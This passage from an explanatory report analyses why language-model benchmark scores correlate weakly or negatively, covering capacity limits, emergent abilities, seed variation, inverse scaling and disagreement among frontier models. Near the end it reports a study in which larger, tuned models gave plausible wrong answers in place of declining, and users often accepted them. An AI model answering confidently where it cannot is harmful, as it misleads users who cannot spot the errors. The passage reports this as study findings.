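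Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that started fine-tuning with the same loss, though replay made a bigger difference than size. The clearest evidence for a capacity limit comes from very small models, but some practical models may face the same trade-off because developers now train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Such trade-offs give a reason why getting better at one task would make a small model worse at another, which the capacity explanation for the Korean results did not do.

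### Why uneven profiles need not mean weak correlations

If every developer used the same training data and methods, small models would all miss roughly the same tasks. Models of one size would have nearly identical scores, so there would be little variation to correlate. As size increased, scores on A, B and C would each rise or stay level, so the correlations across sizes would be positive even though most of the models did better on some tasks than on others.

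Chance can also affect which tasks a small model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that models of the same size can learn a skill at different times, or not at all, depending on the random values their parameters start with. Larger models learned the skills more reliably. Small models trained on identical data could therefore fail to learn somewhat different sets of tasks.

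Differences in training data can have a much larger effect. Suppose half of the developers use the original mixture, with 70% A and 5% C, and the other half use 5% A and 70% C. Some in each group train their models poorly, which reduces what the models learn on every task by 40%. Each cell below gives the percentage of error that a model removes on A and on C.

| Width | Mostly A, trained well | Mostly A, trained poorly | Mostly C, trained well | Mostly C, trained poorly | Correlation between A and C |
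|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83, 0 | 50, 0 | 0, 83 | 0, 50 | −0.89 |
| 13 | 92, 76 | 55, 46 | 76, 92 | 46, 55 | 0.74 |

A model of width 5 can learn task A or task C but not both, so a high score on one goes with a low score on the other. A model of width 13 can learn both, and its scores depend more on how well it was trained than on the choice of data. The correlation between the two scores therefore changes from negative to positive, as it did for some pairs of tests on the Korean leaderboard.

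This example shows that competition for capacity could have produced the Korean pattern, but not that it did. In the OLMo experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters showed almost no interference on a task with an average of one example per batch. Competition could explain the Korean results only if models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lacked the capacity for the skills in question and their developers favoured different skills. The Korean studies tested neither condition.

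## What happens to the correlations when a new ability appears?

When a new ability appears, scores rise on the tasks that need it, while scores on other tasks may have barely begun to rise or already levelled off. Middle-sized models can therefore have the most uneven scores across tasks, and these scores can correlate weakly even if larger models score higher on every task. Chance adds to the effect, because otherwise identical models can differ in whether they acquire the ability.

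### Two tasks that improve at different sizes

Suppose that scores on two tasks depend only on model size and follow the same S-shaped curve, but at different sizes:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, and m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%. For the early task m is 9 (1 billion parameters), and for the late task it is 10.5 (about 32 billion). A score of 0% is chance level and 100% is a perfect score.

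| Parameters | Early task | Late task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 billion | 87 | 2 | 85 |
| 10 billion | 98 | 12 | 86 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap peaks at about 91 points near 5.6 billion parameters. The smallest models can do neither task and the largest can do both, so their scores are more even.

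Both scores rise with every increase in size, so without noise the two tasks rank any group of models in the same order, even where the gap is widest. Suppose luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points to every score, about what a four-option test with 370 questions would produce near chance level. The next table gives the expected Pearson correlations for models spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) across each size bracket.

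| Parameters | Gain on early task | Gain on late task | Correlation without noise | Correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 billion | 37 points | 1.4 points | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 3 to 10 billion | 11 points | 10 points | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 to 30 billion | 1.5 points | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.13 |

This is the attenuation described earlier, but here it affects whichever task is flat. A model with 3 billion parameters will almost always beat one with 1 billion on the early task, but only about 63% of the time on the late task.

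The correlation is lowest where scores on one task rise steeply with model size while scores on the other stay flat. This happens on either side of the size where the gap between the two tasks is widest. Between 3 and 10 billion parameters, the gap is widest but scores on both tasks rise by similar amounts, so the correlation is higher. Pooling all the models from 1 to 30 billion parameters gives a correlation of 0.57, higher than in any of the three size brackets.

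Real tasks may behave somewhat like this, since the factors that Kearns found on the English leaderboard also rise at different model sizes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that abilities appear at particular model sizes became prominent in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a set of over 200 tests written by many contributors. In these examples, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it.

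| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling apart the meanings of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for similar arithmetic. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

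Some jumps also look sharper because each model family has few sizes. PaLM's improvement on Word in Context came between 62 and 540 billion parameters, nearly a ninefold increase. In the example above, a ninefold increase from 10 to 90 billion parameters raises the late task's score from 12% to 86%, even though its curve is smooth.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score answers creates many of the jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if all five are right, which has probability p⁵.

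| Model | Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.03% |
| B | 40% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 8% |
| D | 80% | 33% |
| E | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy per token rises by 20 points at every step, but accuracy on the whole answer rises by 1 point at the first step and 67 at the last. A short test exaggerates the jump further. On 100 such sums, Model B would score zero about 36% of the time, so it could seem to have no ability. A model's errors on different tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

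All-or-nothing scoring can also weaken correlations among small models. Models A and B are 20 points apart per token but only one point apart on whole answers, so a little noise can reverse their order. This fits what Heineman and colleagues found: small models' rankings on mathematics became much more consistent when the score used the probability of the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage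 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks with smooth curves use the same two rules.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because it didn't show why the scores eventually rose or predict the model size at which they would. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to some of the published examples and don't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

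### Plotting ability against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps in performance that better scoring did not remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested saved copies throughout training, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size. On each benchmark, all three models followed nearly the same curve.

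Scores on eight of the benchmarks, including tests of trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K) were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, never did much better than guessing on these four.

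The flat stretch weakened some correlations. Across the saved copies, lower loss went with higher scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.996 for trivia questions but only −0.80 for MMLU and −0.83 for C-Eval. This is a real case of the pattern in the two-curve example, although the data points are training stages of three models rather than separate models.

Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the subject. A model that puts 100% on a random one of four options has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it puts 25% on each option, its score is 0.75, though it is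 no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 before the threshold.

This matters for the earlier dispute because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear under the Brier score. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could also have come from less confident guessing, but there is no way to tell from the published averages.

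In a much simpler artificial setting, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) also reports that models of different sizes learned to recall earlier sequences at about the same loss, although on one measure the smallest model did so at a slightly higher loss. These results compare models trained on the same data. Loss values from different data are not comparable, so a loss of 2.2 is not a general threshold. Size can also matter at equal loss when a task is rare, as in the OLMo experiments described in the previous section.

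If several tasks start to improve at the same loss, their scores should begin to rise together. A new ability can then strengthen the correlations among the tasks that need it and weaken their correlations with other tasks.

### Identical models can split into two groups

Most studies train one model at each size, so they can't show whether a second model with the same design and data would have acquired the same abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this by training many models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values and can also determine the order of its training examples.

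In one experiment, researchers trained 200 copies of each of several small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. No copy of the smallest networks succeeded. At many larger sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually as size increased. The most common result jumped from failure to success, but only at a size well above the one where copies first succeeded.

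All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. When Zhao and colleagues instead measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, the copies still formed two groups.

To test larger models without training them from scratch, they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The result depended on the share of MMLU questions:

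- **5% MMLU:** Most copies scored close to 0%.
- **10% MMLU:** One group scored close to 0%, and the other scored at least 25%, the chance level.
- **More than 20% MMLU:** All copies scored around 25% or higher.

A score near 0% is worse than guessing and means the model failed to give valid answers. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the multiple-choice format, and much less in what they knew about the subjects.

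With 10% MMLU questions, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 consistently scored around chance or higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training could explain some of the difference.

Larger networks can vary more from copy to copy. In a third experiment, small networks were trained to turn English statements into questions, then tested on whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Copies with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most copies with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied a simpler, wrong rule.

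The differences between seeds mentioned in the previous section came from ordinary language models trained from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used ten seeds for each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token rose abruptly, so this jump did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring either.

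The researchers traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use. For a network to repeat a string, some heads must learn to select the previous token and others must learn to find the matching place in the first copy. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. In artificial tasks, networks with more heads learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

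The tasks were simple, and the main analysis used one prompt for each. The jump came at different times for different prompts of the same task, so scores on a benchmark with thousands of questions would probably improve more smoothly.

### How averages hide the split

Suppose successful copies score 90% and the others 5%. If the share of successful copies is 10%, 50% and 90% at three sizes, the average scores are 13.5%, 47.5% and 81.5%. The average at the middle size doesn't describe a typical model, because every copy scores either 90% or 5%. Researchers with only one model per size would see a jump, and its position would depend partly on luck. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, scores on the same task rose in an almost straight line with size for some seeds and suddenly for others.

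Averaging over tasks also hides jumps in scores on individual tasks. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve as scale increased, but scores on individual tasks varied widely and some rose sharply.

### What a split does to correlations within a size bracket

Suppose models of the same size take two tests, X and Y. Scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Some models then randomly acquire a new ability, which adds 40 points to their score on any test that needs it. The effect on the correlation depends on whether one or both tests need the ability.

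| Share of models with the ability | Correlation if only Y needs it | Correlation if X and Y both need it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a share q of the models has the ability, it adds 40² × q × (1 − q) to the variance of each test that needs it. When q is 50%, this adds 400 to an original variance of 25. If only Y needs the ability, the added variance is unrelated to X, so the correlation drops. If both tests need it, the same models gain on both, and the correlation becomes almost perfect.

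This drop has a different cause from attenuation. The models with the ability are better at Y and would still be better on a test with ten times as many questions. Splitting Y into random halves would show that the test is highly reliable. A researcher could therefore rule out measurement error and still wrongly conclude that X and Y have nothing in common, because the correlation would return to 0.8 once every model had the ability.

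The right-hand column can also be misleading. If some small models can't handle the multiple-choice format, as in the Qwen experiment, they will do badly on every multiple-choice test. A strong correlation between such tests might then reflect only whether models can handle the format.

Chance could even make the correlation negative, as different training data did in the previous section's example. If X and Y need different abilities, and each model has room for only one, the correlation falls to −0.89 when half of the models acquire one ability and half acquire the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for capacity in this way in small models, and that the starting values and the order of the data influence which one a model acquires. But the experiments followed one ability at a time, so they don't show whether copies that miss one ability are more likely to acquire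 another.

### Do models of different sizes learn in the same order?

If models acquire abilities in the same order, a small model should resemble an early stage of a larger one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when skills appeared during the training of nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order was consistent across families. Simple skills generally appeared before the complex skills that combine them.

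Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar regularity in how models predict words. They analysed more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some with designs quite different from the usual one. Early in training, a model's word probabilities mostly followed how common each word was. Later they matched the frequencies of two-word sequences most closely, and then those of longer sequences. Larger models moved further from the simple frequencies, so small models seem to follow the same path but not as far. This pattern in word prediction need not hold for benchmark skills such as mathematics.

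Seeds can differ a lot and still learn skills in the same order if the skills differ enough in difficulty. Some skills are equally hard, and their order can be random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* includes an artificial task with 16 parts of the same kind, which different seeds learned in different orders.

A shared order doesn't guarantee strong correlations. Suppose a share a of the models has an early skill, a smaller share b has a late one, and no model has the late skill without the early one. The correlation between having the two skills is

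√(b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)))

If 60% of the models have the early skill and 40% have the late one, the correlation is 0.67. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is only 0.11, even though every model learned the skills in the same order. So if models begin to master two benchmarks at very different sizes, the scores can correlate weakly even when the skills don't conflict.

However, the formula never gives a negative value, so if the negative correlations on the Korean leaderboard reflect real skills, some of the small models must have learned those skills in a different order or lost some of them during tuning.

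## Can growth make a model worse or less reliable at some tasks?

Larger models score lower than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. Researchers have found it mainly on questions that steer a model towards a wrong answer, and on many of these tasks scores rise again at even larger sizes. Inverse scaling could also explain some of the negative correlations on the Korean leaderboard.

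Instruction tuning, longer reasoning and a higher parameter count can each lower a model's score, and many studies change more than one of these at once.

### Larger models repeated more misconceptions

A model that learns to predict human text also learns the false things that people often write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

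The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best result came from GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

The scoring favoured small models, which gave less informative answers, because an answer counted as truthful if it made no false claim, even if it was useless. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which gives no credit for empty answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version, so the small models' higher scores do not show that they knew the truth.

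Lin and colleagues had also removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score. But the GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar decline, even though no questions were removed based on their answers. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the decline was specific to the misconceptions.

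Newer models show the opposite trend. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which uses *TruthfulQA* as one of its two tests, accuracy rose with size in every model family tested. Among the smallest models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 22.4%, below the chance level of about 26%.

Training has made a large difference too. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a DeepSeek R1 model with 8 billion parameters was truthful on 70% of the questions. The comparison with GPT-3's 58% is rough, because an AI model, rather than people, judged the answers. The DeepSeek model answered only 4% of the questions correctly in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, so a model can avoid many misconceptions without knowing many facts.

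### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more tasks of this kind. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show that failure would matter in practice. People agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked, so errors in the answer keys do not explain the declines.

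In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six (U-shaped scaling), and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues also give GPT-4 results for six tasks.

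| Suspected cause | Task | PaLM as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Copy a sentence without correcting its mistake | Falls, then rises | not reported |
| | End a famous saying with a different word | Falls, then rises | Worse than chance |
| | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | not reported |
| | Ignore an instruction hidden in a text | Falls | not reported |
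| Imitation of human errors | Infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Falls, then rises | Almost perfect |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Break a repeating pattern | Falls | Mixed |
| | Answer a question containing "not" | Falls, then rises | not reported |
| | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises | not reported |
| | Choose the information that is new | Falls | Good |
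| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then rises | Perfect |
| | Solve algebra problems after repetitive examples | Rises | Almost perfect |

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that distraction explains the U-shape. For example, a question might ask which of two things a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon. A small model answers at random. A middle-sized model associates beagles with dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it chooses "dog". A large model accounts for the "not" and chooses "pigeon". The middle-sized model scores worst even though it has learned more than the small one. This explanation is plausible, but Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test it.

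Distraction explains the memorisation tasks less well, because larger models also memorise more. When asked to change the end of a famous saying, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Scores on U-shaped tasks also do not always recover fully. On four of the six, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest.

The scores depended heavily on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, the four falling tasks became U-shaped or flat. On the "if P then Q" task, an example with written-out reasoning raised the scores of PaLM models of every size to nearly 100%. The original scores on this task were also unusually sensitive to bias. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model with a slight preference for "No" could score close to zero.

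Most model families in the contest had no instruction tuning, so tuning cannot be the main cause of the declines, though it did make some of them worse. On the copying task, scores fell more steeply in tuned families from OpenAI and Anthropic. The effects of parameter count and training data are harder to separate because McKenzie and colleagues measured scale by training compute. On some tasks, scores also fell as a model of fixed size trained on more text.

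The contest cannot show how common inverse scaling is, since people chose tasks to submit by looking for scores that fell as models grew. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) cites a count of 12 such tasks among 204 in BIG-Bench, or about 6%.

### From negative to positive correlations

The distraction explanation can make correlations change sign. Suppose each question has two options. Let t be the share of questions on which a model can do the real task, and d the share on which the wrong option tempts it. If these are independent, and the model guesses when it can't do the real task and isn't tempted, its score is

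score = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

In the table, d and t rise with size along the same curves as the early and late tasks in the previous section. On the ordinary test, scores rise 20 points for every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Ordinary test | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 49 |
| 1 billion | 40 | 25 |
| 3 billion | 50 | 8 |
| 10 billion | 60 | 13 |
| 30 billion | 70 | 48 |
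| 100 billion | 80 | 88 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 100 |

The correlation between the tests is −0.99 for the three smallest models and almost 1 for the three models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. Across all seven models it is 0.65, which does not show this reversal.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real models. Across the eight Pythia models, scores on HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was above 0.78. These were base models, so instruction tuning did not cause the change. Pairs of tests without TruthfulQA nearly always improved together.

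Amin estimates that the relation turns positive at 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family, 3.5 billion in Pythia and 7 billion in Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin describes as trained on carefully selected data, showed no negative phase at the sizes tested. The turning points are uncertain because each family has few models. For Pythia, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest model in the family. The correlation across all eight Pythia sizes is −0.989, so any recovery within that range must be small.

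Amin also argues that benchmarks "lock together" in larger models. The effective dimensionality of five benchmarks fell from 1.38 in the negative phase to 1.22 in the positive one. If the four smaller components are equal, the first component's share of the variance rises only from about 85% to 90%. The comparison is partly circular, because Amin sorted the models by whether *TruthfulQA* scores rose or fell as HellaSwag scores rose.

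### Does inverse scaling fit the Korean results?

Inverse scaling fits the Ko-TruthfulQA results better than a simple lack of capacity does. A lack of capacity produces a negative correlation between benchmarks only if different small models learn different skills, while inverse scaling requires only that the models differ in size. For example, if size correlated at 0.7 with Ko-HellaSwag scores and −0.5 with Ko-TruthfulQA scores among models below 3 billion parameters, this would produce a correlation of −0.35 between the two benchmarks.

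Inverse scaling also predicts which test should stand out and roughly where the correlation should turn positive. It could explain why Ko-TruthfulQA and Ko-HellaSwag were almost uncorrelated in Park and Kim's early data. Those data pooled models of all sizes, so a negative correlation among small models could have cancelled a positive one among larger models.

However, it does not explain Ko-CommonGen v2, which does not target misconceptions. The Korean leaderboard also includes many fine-tuned models, whereas Amin studied base models. Some misconceptions in the English test may be rare in Korean text, which would give larger Korean models less chance to learn them. The Korean papers do not report whether Ko-TruthfulQA scores fell with size below 3 billion parameters. The leaderboard's operators could check this by plotting the scores against parameter count.

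### Questions that only smaller models get right

A larger model can also do worse on individual questions even when its overall score is higher. To measure these losses, researchers have to separate them from chance variation. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), a BERT-Large model did worse than a smaller BERT-Base model on 4.5% of questions, but two BERT-Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8%.

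Zhong and colleagues therefore trained ten models of each size from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 50 fine-tuned models per size. For every question, they calculated how often models of each size were right. They mainly compared BERT-Mini, which has 4 layers, with BERT-Large, which has 24, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

To estimate the effect of luck, they mixed the sizes. Each of two groups contained half of the small models and half of the large ones, so any difference between the groups had to be chance. They then counted the questions on which accuracy dropped by at least 40 percentage points:

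- **From small to large models:** 4.22% of questions.
- **Between the mixed groups:** 0.35% of questions.

The difference, about 4%, is a minimum estimate of the share of questions on which the larger models were really worse, even though their overall accuracy was 10 points higher. The method also found real losses on two other tasks, and the minimum estimates for the three tasks ranged from 1% to 4%.

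Faulty labels explain some of these losses. One of the researchers, who didn't know which group each question came from, judged that 66% of the labels were clearly correct on questions where larger models did much worse, compared with 86% on the rest. Some real losses remained after allowing for bad labels, but the researchers could not find a pattern in them. All these models are very small by current standards.

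Hakim looked for similar losses in 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of 1,485 questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28 points. Hakim had no repeated training runs to estimate the effect of luck, so the true share could be lower.

### Longer answers and longer reasoning

Hakim attributes much of the loss to long-winded answers. On the 115 questions, four larger models averaged 40.2% with ordinary prompts and 66.5% with prompts that asked for short answers. Three small models lost about 3 points when asked for short answers. Their lead over the larger models shrank from 44 points to 15, and on mathematics and science questions the larger models moved ahead.

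Some of this improvement probably comes from how Hakim chose the questions. Larger models had already failed them with the ordinary prompts, and the settings made each model repeat its answer when the prompt stayed the same. Any new wording would have given the models another chance, and since larger models do better on most questions, that could even have put them ahead of smaller ones. Testing the models with an irrelevant change to the prompt would show how much of the gain came from brevity. Hakim suggests that tuning on human feedback may teach models to give long answers, so the losses may not come from parameter count alone.

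Asking for more reasoning can also help larger models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined models that process images and text and found 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one on a subtask. These were a minority of all comparisons, and many involved visual perception or spatial reasoning across several images. When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. It overtook the smaller model in 101 cases, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96. As in Hakim's experiment, some of the recovery was probably due to chance, because the researchers selected cases that the larger model had lost. The larger models may also have seen more of the test questions during training.

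*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which a model becomes less accurate as it spends more computation reasoning about its answer. The parameter count does not change, so these declines are separate from the effect of model size.

### More answers and more mistakes

Users may find it harder to know when to trust a model even when its accuracy rises. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information. They classified responses as correct, wrong or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

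Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions. Many of the avoidant responses turned into plausible wrong answers. An invented example shows why "less reliable" depends on the measure:

| Model | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of failures | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
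| Newer | 60% | 5% | 35% | 88% | 37% |

The newer model gives more wrong answers, and when it fails, it nearly always answers wrongly instead of avoiding the question. But the answers it gives are more likely to be correct. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the share of failures that are wrong answers, which matters most when users can't spot mistakes. In a separate experiment, they found that people often accepted wrong answers as correct.

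Comparing nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without tuning helps separate the effect of size from that of tuning. Tuned models avoided questions much less often and gave many more wrong answers. Wrong answers also became more common among untuned models as training compute increased, so tuning was not the only cause. However, the untuned models' avoidant responses were mostly text that didn't answer the question, so a drop in such responses doesn't mean that models became less able to admit ignorance.

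Models continued to make mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the questions that people rated easiest, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The GPT comparison is not clear evidence about size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-4 is. Human difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to what is easy for a model. A short anagram, for example, is easy for someone who sees the letters, but a language model reads tokens, which can each contain several letters.

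The main objection is that the study tested a limited and now dated set of models. An outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that a study like this has to settle on a fixed set. All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning. They later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they call anecdotal, cannot show whether such failures have become more or less common.

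Other measures of reliability improve with size. In the 2026 study of small models' uncertainty, models of every size typically stated between 80% and 100% confidence in their answers, but larger models were right more often, so their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger and tuned models were less sensitive to the wording of a question.

Consistency between runs is a separate problem. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on automating medical assessments. Several were almost perfectly accurate whenever they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A benchmark that tests each model once could rank such a model among the best. The study did not examine parameter count, so it does not show whether larger models fail this way more or less often.

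## Do benchmarks still agree among the strongest models?

Benchmarks agree about as closely across broad samples of recent models as they did among older models. The main evidence of a decline comes from Krakauer, who found weaker agreement after the arrival of reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. That finding depends on very few models and could be due to chance. However, the ranking of the few leading models changes from one set of benchmarks to another, and Anthropic's Claude models have kept the same main strength for several generations.

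This evidence concerns capability and release date more than size, because developers rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models. Neither is a good substitute for size. For example, Epoch AI gives a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from April 2026 a score of 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model from July 2024 scores 129.

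### Four periods of language models

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, only 13 of which have a known parameter count. More than half of the scores are missing, so the main comparison uses the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a test of short programming problems). Krakauer split these models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each.

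In the table, an eigenvalue is the amount of variance a component captures. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues in each period should add up to 4.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
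| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to changes in how developers built models. In the second period, they all built larger models and trained them on more data, so models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Developers then began to specialise, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 added a second dimension of difference, separating deep reasoning from broad recall.

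The published second eigenvalues are too large. In the last period, the first component has 64% of the variance and so an eigenvalue of 2.56. That leaves 1.44 for all the others together, so the second cannot be 1.88. The same check rules out 1.24 in the first period. The likely cause is that one step of the calculation divided by the number of models, n, and the next by n − 1, which inflates every eigenvalue by a factor of n/(n − 1) but doesn't change the shares of variance. The corrected column removes this factor, and its values for the two middle periods match those in Krakauer's appendix.

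The correction matters because Krakauer uses the common rule that a component is worth keeping if its eigenvalue is above 1, which means it captures more variance than a single benchmark. The second component no longer meets this rule in the first period. It does in the last period, but the rule is lenient in small samples. When Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among seven models, which removes any real relation between benchmarks, the second eigenvalue still exceeded 1.51 in 5% of cases. The corrected value of 1.41 is below that threshold, which would probably be higher with only four models. Krakauer also accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

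### Could chance or a narrow range explain the fall?

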